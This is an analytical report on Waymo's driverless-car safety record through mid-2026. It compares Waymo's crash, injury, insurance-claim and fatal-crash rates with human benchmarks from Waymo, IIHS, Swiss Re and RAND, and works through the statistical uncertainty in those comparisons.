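In an imaginary city with two cells, human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in a quiet district. If people drive the same number of miles in each, the ordinary human rate is 5. If Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown, the reweighted human rate is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2, or 6.8. That is the rate human drivers would have if they split their miles between the cells as Waymo does.

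Based on Waymo's miles through June 2024, the correction raised the human rate in San Francisco by 38% for injury crashes, 32% for airbag crashes and 47% for serious-injury crashes. It was smaller in Phoenix, and in Los Angeles it left the serious-injury rate almost unchanged. The correction at first worked against Waymo by lowering the human rate, because its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer crashes than the rest of the city. The corrected rate rose above the uncorrected one as Waymo moved into the crowded northeast.

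The correction is approximate because traffic counts for small local roads are missing, police sometimes record locations imprecisely, and one cell can contain both a busy avenue and quiet side streets. Chen and colleagues expect coarse cells to make the correction too small. Even a perfect correction for location would not account for whether drivers were sober or how old their cars were.

### Results through June 2026

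Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had (55 fewer), 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (357 fewer) and 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer). These were still the latest figures on Waymo's page on November 25, 2026.

The Bay Area figures come from multiplying each crash rate by 82.4 million miles. At 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 553 over that distance, while Waymo, at 0.67, had about 55.

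| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 6.71 | 0.67 | 553 | 55 | 90% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.93 | 0.32 | 159 | 26 | 84% |
| Airbag in the car itself | 1.13 | 0.06 | 93 | 5 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.39 | 0.02 | 32 | 2 | 94% |

Waymo lists the miles under "San Francisco Bay Area" and the rates under "San Francisco", but both labels refer to the same area, because weighting each area's human injury rate by its miles gives the overall human rate of 3.77.

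The row for airbag deployments in the rider's own car matters most to a rider, since those crashes are hard enough to endanger the people inside. Deaths are too rare to compare separately, so Waymo counts them with serious injuries.

The Bay Area's 90% reduction in injury crashes is larger than the overall 82% mainly because the human rate there is so high. Across Waymo's five areas, its injury rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco's human injury rate is more than three times Phoenix's, but its human rate of airbag crashes is only about one and a half times as high. San Francisco has many pedestrians and cyclists, who can be hurt in crashes that set off no airbag, and police there may also record minor injuries more often. If differences in police recording account for much of the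 gap, the 84% reduction in airbag crashes is the more reliable figure.

### Luck and small counts

A fleet whose risk stays constant will still have more crashes in some years than in others. Waymo accounts for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur over a given amount of driving. It uses this distribution to calculate the range of underlying crash rates that could plausibly have produced the number of crashes it observed.

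Waymo had two serious-injury crashes in the Bay Area, against 32 expected from human drivers over the same miles. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's long-run average over that distance is about 0.2 to 7.2 crashes, and even the upper limit is more than three-quarters below the human figure. Waymo had 55 injury crashes, with an interval of roughly 41 to 72, against 553 expected.

Almost all the uncertainty in the comparison comes from Waymo's data, because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities. Waymo shows this with an earlier result of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% below the human rate. The difference would have been statistically significant even if the human rate had come from only 10 million miles of driving, and beyond 100 million human miles the range of uncertainty barely narrows.

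The first published comparison, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.1 million miles through October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was based on about three crashes, and one more would have cut the reduction from 85% to 80%. The overall injury result is now based on about 183 crashes, but the serious-injury result is still based on three, two in the Bay Area and one in Phoenix. If a police report later showed that one more Bay Area crash was serious, the Bay Area's serious-injury reduction would drop from 94% to 91%.

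These ranges account only for chance variation. They assume that the human crash rate is correct and that crashes are independent, so they leave out the risk that a faulty update affects the whole fleet.

### Which crashes Waymo avoids

Waymo also compares injury crashes by type. These figures cover all five areas, and every reduction in the table is statistically significant.

| Injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's count | Reduction |
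|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes avoided, or 46%. In the previous release from Waymo (2026), University of Michigan researcher Carol Flannagan called the intersection results "particularly positive" because intersections remain dangerous, especially for people outside cars.

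Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in front-to-rear crashes. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has 41% fewer front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment than human drivers, also a much smaller reduction than for airbag crashes overall. One likely reason is that the count ignores fault. A Waymo hit from behind at a red light counts the same as a Waymo that hits the car ahead, and software can do little about an inattentive driver behind it. Unexpected stops could also lead to such crashes, but Waymo's table doesn't separate the causes. Even with crashes that follow when a Waymo stops in the road included, its front-to-rear injury crashes are about half as common as those of human drivers.

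*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also supports this pattern, without using any mileage data, including Waymo's count of its own miles. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with the mix among human drivers. If one type of crash falls by more than crashes overall, its share of the total must shrink. The results agree with Waymo's on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but a comparison of shares cannot show how much crashes fell overall.

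### Reworking the figure with less favorable assumptions

Waymo chose both the underreporting adjustment and the reweighting, and each raises the human rate in San Francisco. Empty miles may also lower Waymo's injury rate, because an empty car has no occupant to injure and nearly half of Waymo's California miles are empty. The table below shows the Bay Area injury result recalculated with each of these three factors treated less favorably to Waymo.

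| Assumption | Human rate | Waymo rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| No underreporting adjustment | 4.56 | 0.67 | 85% |
| No reweighting by location | 4.86 | 0.67 | 86% |
| Neither adjustment | 3.31 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Every Waymo injury crash happened with a passenger aboard | 6.71 | 1.29 | 81% |
| All three changes together | 3.31 | 1.29 | 61% |

The rows without reweighting are approximate because they use the 38% correction from mid-2024. The rows about passengers use the statewide share of empty miles from the third quarter of 2026 and rest on the extreme assumption that no empty Waymo was ever in a crash that hurt a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone in another car. Even in the last row, which is harsher on Waymo than the evidence warrants, Waymo's rate is well below the human rate.

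Airbag crashes are a simpler check on the effect of empty cars. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. The airbag comparison also has no underreporting adjustment, so it avoids two of the three doubts.

### Time of day

The figures on Waymo's page aren't adjusted for time of day, because the government's traffic counts are annual averages. This matters because Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person. Human drivers do only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but their crash rates in those hours are two to six times the overall average, depending on the city and the day.

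*Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses hourly traffic data from the company Inrix to match human drivers to Waymo by place, day and hour over 127 million miles through September 2025. Human drivers who followed Waymo's schedule and routes would have had 1.4 to 1.7 times the ordinary crash rate. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes (95% range for serious-injury crashes: 78% to 100%).

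Waymo's rates of injury crashes and airbag crashes were significantly lower than those of human drivers in every period the study examined. Serious injuries were so rare that the difference in their rate was significant only in some late-evening and overnight periods. Of the 359 injury crashes that Waymo avoided, 189 would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

A comparison that ignores the time of day understates Waymo's advantage over the average driver. But a passenger may not gain as much at 2 a.m. by choosing Waymo over Uber, because late-night crash rates for human drivers include drunk drivers, whom ride-hailing passengers expect to avoid. Waymo says no public data give crash rates for taxi or ride-hailing drivers in enough detail to compare them with Waymo in the same way.

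### Old and new software

Waymo adds up all its rider-only miles since 2020, although it has changed its software many times. Safety could have declined recently without making the lifetime average look bad. Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown fast, and that splitting the data by software release would leave too few crashes to compare.

Subtracting one release from the next gives a rough check on a single quarter. The previous release covered just over 220 million miles through March 2026 and reported 707 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. By this estimate, Waymo had between 22 and 33 injury crashes from April to June 2026, when human drivers would have had about 160. That is a reduction of 80% to 86%, in line with the lifetime figure. This assumes that Waymo did not revise its earlier counts or the human benchmark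 between releases. One quarter is enough to rule out a large rise in ordinary crashes, but not a new fault that shows up once in a hundred million miles.

### No freeway comparison

Waymo has not published a comparison of its freeway crashes with those of human drivers. It says it has driven too few freeway miles to make one and will report freeways separately once it has enough. The reductions above therefore can't be applied to a ride on US 101 or Interstate 280.

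It is also unclear whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. The September 2025 release notes define the total as the rider-only miles traveled in each location, without mentioning road type, while Waymo compares the resulting rates with human rates for surface streets. If the total includes freeway miles, the comparison is biased in Waymo's favor, because it treats those miles as if they were driven on surface streets, which are more dangerous than freeways.

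Even if half of the 82.4 million Bay Area miles were on freeways and all 55 injury crashes happened on surface streets, Waymo's surface-street rate would be about 1.3 per million miles, 80% below the human rate of 6.71. The actual share of freeway miles must be far smaller than half, since Waymo describes them as limited.

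## What outside researchers and insurers found

The crash rates on Waymo's safety page come from its own staff. Two outside organizations have measured the same fleet by other methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, counted crashes. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to count insurance claims. Both found that Waymo does much better than human drivers overall, but IIHS's figures for San Francisco are less favorable than Waymo's.

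### How IIHS chose which crashes to count

In *Rise of the machines* (2026), IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger used the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. In those years operators had to report almost any physical contact, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Human drivers report far less to the police. Waymo allows for this difference by raising the human crash rate, while the IIHS researchers counted only the robotaxi crashes that police would normally hear about.

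The three researchers first merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, that happened while a person was driving, or that weren't really crashes, along with two that had no usable description. For each of the remaining 736, they read the operator's written account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. Two of the three had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes the robotaxis' record look worse.

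By this test, 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, were reportable. Waymo had 89 of them, 64 with no human driver in the car. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

### IIHS's results

The table gives crashes per million miles on surface streets for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same urban areas and years.

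| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The overall rate ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the data are consistent with a reduction of 60% to 75%. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, too few to tell us much. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, so its mix of cities differs from that of the human total, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%.

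Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of single-vehicle crashes was 85% lower. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human-driven cars, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Waymo did worse only in crashes with cyclists, at 19% above the human rate, but it had three such crashes, too few to show a real difference. Waymo's later figures, which cover far more miles, show a large reduction in cyclist injuries.

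The comparison is only partly independent because Waymo supplied both the mileage and the written accounts of its crashes, and the wording of such accounts can matter. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang had an AI model read the narratives in federal crash reports and compared its answers with the reports' separate data on which part of each car made contact. The contact data showed the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them from the operators' descriptions. Even using the contact data, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

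Deciding what a reasonable person would report also takes judgment. Jang's model, following written rules, marked 26.8% of crashes as reportable in a set chosen to match the IIHS set, while the IIHS share was 21.6%. If the higher share applied evenly to Waymo, its count would rise from 64 crashes to about 79, and the reduction would fall from 68% to 61%.

IIHS checked its judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. It found such signs in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the "no" crashes. The researchers took this as evidence that they had counted too many crashes. But "no" was by far the largest group, and applying the percentages to all three groups gives about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. Scaling Waymo's total up to match gives a reduction of about 64%. The overall finding holds whether Waymo's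 total is adjusted down or up.

The study stops at the end of 2024, so it covers less than a fifth of the rider-only miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

### Why the San Francisco reduction is only 35%

Streetsblog SF (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the IIHS research "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". That is fair for the overall result but less so for San Francisco, where IIHS found 25 crashes against about 38 expected from human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 58%. If Jang's higher share applied there too, Waymo would have about 31 crashes, a reduction of 19%, which would not be statistically significant.

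Splitting the crashes by whether anyone was hurt shows where the weak result comes from. These rates per million miles follow from IIHS's counts:

| Area | Human, no recorded injury | Waymo, no recorded injury | Human, injury | Waymo, injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 2.26 | 0.77 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| Phoenix | 3.28 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.25 |

In San Francisco, Waymo had slightly more crashes without a recorded injury than human drivers did, but about three-quarters fewer crashes with a recorded injury. The human rate of no-injury crashes is unusually low there, at half the Los Angeles rate and a third of the Phoenix rate.

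Reporting habits probably explain much of this. Arizona requires a police report at $300 of damage and California at $1,000, which would push Phoenix's rate up. But Los Angeles has the same threshold as San Francisco and twice the rate. One likely reason is that Bay Area drivers or police seldom file reports when nobody is hurt. IIHS counted Waymo's crashes by whether a reasonable person would report them, using the same standard everywhere, so Waymo would look worse than it is in places where people report less. Streetsblog SF also suggests that uneven police reporting may explain the 35%. Waymo's concentration in the dense city could contribute too, since crowded streets produce more low-speed collisions than the suburbs included in IIHS's human figure.

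Injury crashes are the better guide for a passenger. Waymo had five in San Francisco, about 76% fewer than the roughly 20 that human drivers would have had. Because there were so few crashes, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is wide, from about 43% to 92%, which includes the 90% reduction that Waymo reports for the Bay Area.

### Two human injury rates, five times apart

The two studies differ much more on the injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco. IIHS puts it at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo at 6.71. Both use police-reported crashes and count vehicles in crashes on surface streets.

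Waymo's underreporting adjustment, a factor of about 1.47, explains some of the gap. Applying it to IIHS's rates shows how closely the two studies agree elsewhere:

| Area | IIHS human rate | With underreporting adjustment | Waymo's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

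In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment explains essentially all of the difference. This makes a general flaw in either method less likely and suggests a cause specific to San Francisco and, to a lesser degree, Austin.

The choice of years slightly changes IIHS's human injury rate for the San Francisco area, which is 1.27 with 2024 included and 1.39 without it. The rate was 1.39 in both 2022 and 2023, then fell to 1.09 in 2024. The government's estimate of miles driven on the area's surface streets rose 29% that year, while police-reported crashes fell 4%. The IIHS researchers suspect a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

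Waymo's reweighting by location adds another 38%, going by its mid-2024 figure. The steps so far are:

| Step | Human injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| IIHS, 2022 to 2024 | 1.27 |
| Leaving out 2024 | 1.39 |
| Adding the underreporting adjustment | 2.04 |
| Adding the reweighting | 2.82 |
| Waymo's published rate | 6.71 |

Waymo's human figure is still about 2.4 times as high as IIHS's. The most likely explanation for the remaining gap is that the two figures cover different areas. IIHS's covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo's starts from the counties where it operates, and in the years IIHS studied, its service was roughly within San Francisco County. A dense city center can easily have several times the injury rate of its suburbs, and combining them would hide that difference.

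Removing both of Waymo's adjustments from 6.71 leaves about 3.31. By a rough calculation, whether the boundary could explain the remaining gap with IIHS's 1.39 depends on the city's share of the urban area's surface-street miles. If the city had that 3.31 crash rate and a tenth of the miles, the rest of the area would need a rate of about 1.18 to produce IIHS's figure, which is believable. If the city had a fifth of the miles, the rest would need a rate of about 0.91. That looks low for an area that includes Oakland, since it is well below the rate IIHS found in any of its four cities.

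IIHS may also have undercounted human crashes. California's police data often lack coordinates, so the researchers matched crashes to the urban area by city and region names, and any crash they missed would lower the human crash rate. However, they used the same method in Los Angeles, where the two studies agree. The 38% reweighting figure may also be out of date. Waymo has since expanded down the Peninsula to San José, and a larger, quieter area would need a larger correction to represent city driving.

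The factor of 2.4 remains unexplained. A rate for human drivers in San Francisco County alone, calculated by IIHS's method, would resolve much of the uncertainty. The researchers decided against county rates because calculating them would have required extra assumptions and a lot of time.

The two studies also give different injury rates for Waymo itself, 0.31 from IIHS and 0.67 from Waymo. Waymo counted every reported injury, while IIHS left out injuries from crashes it thought would not have been reported to the police. Across all operators, IIHS judged 34 of 75 crashes with a minor, moderate or serious injury to be non-reportable. The studies also cover different periods.

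A comparison deliberately unfavorable to Waymo uses Waymo's higher rate for itself and IIHS's lower rate for human drivers, raised only for underreporting. The rates are then 0.67 and 1.87, a reduction of 64%. If the boundary explains most of the gap between the two human benchmarks, Waymo's benchmark is more accurate for trips within the city, and the real reduction is closer to 90%.

### Insurance claims

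A liability claim is a demand for money from someone who says another driver caused their injury or damage. Claims therefore give some indication of who was responsible, which crash counts don't, and they cover damaged cars as well as injured people.

Waymo (2023) announced the first Swiss Re study, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. It found no bodily injury claims at all and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had. The second, which Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024, covered 25.3 million miles through July 2024 and added Los Angeles and Austin. NBC Bay Area gives the counts behind it:

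| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The human benchmark draws on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Because Waymo had few claims, the reduction could be anywhere from about 78% to 95% for property damage and from about 72% to 99% for bodily injury.

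Part of Waymo's advantage could come from the average human driver having an older car, so the last column compares Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which more often have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions imply that these newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer claims than the average car, a small difference next to Waymo's advantage. People who own newer cars may also drive differently, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the car from that of the driver.

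Swiss Re led the research, but Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, and John Scanlon, who worked on Waymo's own human benchmark, helped write the second study. Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the work as a "non-paid partnership". Swiss Re supplied the human claims data, which makes the research a useful check on the police records, but the Waymo side of the comparison still depends on the company.

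Gode told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric" because insurers sometimes pay for reasons other than responsibility. People may also be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbor, which would inflate Waymo's count, but the car's recordings may discourage weak claims.

Waymo's safety page, which has crash data through June 2026, still relies on these two studies for insurance claims. Insurers' newer work also uses them as reference points, along with other Waymo research. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing driverless-car insurance, reviews both studies and estimates Waymo's exposure from the mileage milestones the company announces. The second study covers only about 9% of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026, so it cannot show whether claims have stayed as rare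 during the fleet's rapid growth.

### Critics who start from the raw crash reports

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety agency, is a well-known critic of claims that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. She compared crashes reported by Waymo and Cruise in the early years of their services with human crash rates and concluded that the robotaxis had more nonfatal crashes per mile.

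IIHS's data show how such a result can arise. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes in 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million, before the researchers excluded those they judged not reportable. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 83% higher than the human rate before the exclusions and 68% lower after them.

Waymo's main reply, which is convincing, is that crash counts for its cars and for human drivers use different reporting thresholds. In 2019, more than half of all American crashes went unreported to police. For Waymo's driverless cars merely to match the human rate, about 203 of the 372 crashes, or 55%, would have to be ones a reasonable person would report. IIHS put the share at 17%, and Jang's stricter reading would not bring it anywhere near 55%.

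Waymo also asks people to look at rates instead of totals, because a growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car becomes safer. IIHS counted 16 reportable Waymo crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but Waymo's annual mileage rose from 9.1 million to 40 million, so its crash rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles.

Some crashes in the federal data also look more serious than they were. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators often tow a car that can't continue driving itself, even if it has little damage, so treating every tow as a sign of a bad crash overstates how bad robotaxi crashes are.

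The June 2025 change to the federal reporting rules should make raw comparisons less lopsided. They will still be biased, because human drivers will still not report some crashes of the kind that companies must report, and a minor collision can still break an expensive sensor.

Waymo's reply doesn't resolve the problem that outside researchers depend on companies choosing to share their mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside Zoox, for example, can calculate its crash rate in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also think their own method of reading every crash narrative is unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but says the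 present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

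## Fatal crashes and the miles needed to judge them

Waymo and IIHS both had enough injury crashes to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but deaths are much rarer. In the four urban areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, police recorded 330,541 human drivers in crashes with a nonfatal injury on surface streets and 4,895 in fatal crashes. So a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have to drive about 68 times as far to be in 100 fatal crashes as to be in 100 nonfatal injury crashes.

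### What a record without deaths can prove

Suppose a fleet's true rate of fatal crashes is r per mile and it drives N miles. On average it would have m = r × N fatal crashes, but the actual number varies by chance. The Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its injury figures, gives the chance of exactly k fatal crashes:

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. For zero crashes, the formula simplifies to e^(−m). A fleet that averages one fatal crash over a given distance has a 37% chance of having none over that distance. That chance is 14% if the average is two and 5% if it is three.

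This gives a handy rule. If a fleet drives N miles without a fatal crash, a true rate above 3/N would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time, so 3/N is the 95% upper limit on the fleet's rate. (The exact number is 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.)

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the answer, 275 million miles.

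The two researchers used a slightly different formula, which assumes each mile has an independent probability R of passing without a death. The chance of n such miles in a row is then R^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R), which gives the same answer as the first formula for rates this small. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

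That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out harder ones:

| What the fleet has to show | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

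Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the count. The last row gives the distance needed for an 80% chance that the data will show the fleet is 20% better, if it really is. For a fleet only 5% better, the distance is 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Waymo reached such distances by selling rides. Its rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the Bay Area rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to an earlier version of Waymo's data page, to 262.7 million six months later. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about a year and a half. But the evidence came only after the public was already riding in the cars and sharing the streets with them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*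 (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately before then.

### No deaths in the first 50 million miles

In the places where Waymo drove, human drivers covered about 222 billion miles off the freeways, and 4,895 drivers were in fatal crashes, according to IIHS data. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice RAND's figure. The rate is higher partly because RAND counted people killed, while IIHS counted every driver in a fatal crash, so a two-car collision that kills one person counts twice in its data. RAND also included freeways, which are safer per mile.

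Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study. Human drivers would have had 1.1 on average over that distance. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a 33% chance (e^(−1.1)) of no fatal crashes. By the 3/N rule, the upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

### Fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo

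Westword, a Denver newspaper, counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026. Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them.

| Date | Place | What the Waymo was doing | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2025 | San Francisco | Standing in a line of traffic when another car hit it from behind | Police arrested the driver of a speeding car for vehicular manslaughter |
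| September 14, 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | Slowing to turn right when a motorcycle hit it from behind | Police searched for the driver of another car, who ran over the motorcyclist and fled |
| August 7, 2026 | Dallas | Slowing when an SUV threw a pedestrian into it | Police reportedly found nobody at fault |

In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light at 6th and Harrison Streets. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* reports that the car was going about 95 mph and that there was an arrest. The crash killed a passenger in one of the other vehicles and injured seven people. NBC Bay Area reported that it was the first fatal crash in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

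The Tempe crash happened at about 1:20 a.m. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, that its car was moving at 8 mph and yielding to a pedestrian crossing a parking lot entrance. The motorcycle struck the car's left rear corner and the rider fell into the road. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) said another car hit the rider less than a second later. This account comes from Waymo, and an operator's report to NHTSA does not settle who was at fault.

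The Dallas crash happened late at night on Maple Avenue. According to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo was going about 24 mph when it detected a man entering the road 150 feet ahead, and it began to slow. An SUV doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit the man from behind and threw him about 30 feet. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by the time the man struck its left rear side. Axios describes this contact as the Waymo striking the man, and cites a Forbes report for the finding that nobody was at fault.

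All three Waymos were empty, so no Waymo passenger died in these crashes. If the share of empty miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 holds for the whole record, passengers were aboard for about 141 million of the 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. The 3/N rule gives an upper limit of about 2.1 per 100 million miles for a passenger's risk of a fatal crash, or one in 9 million for a 5-mile trip, though the real risk may be far lower.

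A Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. That crash is not in the table because the child's injuries were minor, according to the NTSB, the federal crash investigator.

### Two fatal crashes in 271 million miles

At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about 6 fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have no fatal crashes 0.3% of the time, one or none 1.8% of the time, and two or fewer 6.3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, there would be significant evidence that Waymo is safer only if it had one fatal crash or none.

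Waymo had two fatal crashes, not counting the one in Dallas, which came after June. That is 67% below the human figure, but the difference narrowly misses statistical significance. Allowing for chance, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it.

The two crashes should count even though Waymo did not cause them, because the human figure also includes drivers who were not at fault. A pileup like the one in San Francisco adds one vehicle to Waymo's count and six to the human count.

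Each additional fatal crash increases the distance Waymo must drive to demonstrate a fatal crash rate below the human rate. The table shows these distances, using the same 5% standard.

| Fatal crashes so far | Expected number needed from human drivers | Miles at 2.2 per 100 million | Miles at RAND's 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 136 million | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 215 million | 435 million |
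| 2 | 6.3 | 286 million | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 352 million | 711 million |

With Dallas included, Waymo needs about 352 million miles. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach that total a little over five months after June if no other fatal crash occurs.

Failing this test is also weak evidence against Waymo. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 20% chance of at most one fatal crash in 271 million miles. It would need roughly 900 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

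Waymo's Bay Area record alone is too short to show much about deaths. Waymo had one fatal crash in 82.4 million miles there, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.8 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's fatal crash rate were the same as that of human drivers, it would have had a 16% chance of having no fatal crashes over those miles.

### How much depends on the human rate

Two fatal crashes would be statistically significant if the human rate were 2.32 per 100 million miles instead of 2.2. The IIHS figure is an average over whole urban areas, and it isn't precise enough to support a conclusion that depends on such a small difference.

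| Human fatal-crash rate per 100 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Chance of two or fewer | Most crashes that would still be significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 23% | 0 |
| 2.2 | 6.0 | 6.3% | 1 |
| 2.9 | 7.9 | 1.5% | 3 |

Neither IIHS nor Waymo's safety page gives death rates for individual cities. Waymo's human benchmarks for serious injury or worse do vary by city, from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco. San Francisco accounts for 12% of the human miles in the IIHS data but 30% of Waymo's. If deaths varied between cities as serious injuries do, the human death rate for Waymo's mix of cities would be about a third higher than the IIHS average, or 2.9. Waymo's late hours also suggest a higher rate, because human drivers crash more at night.

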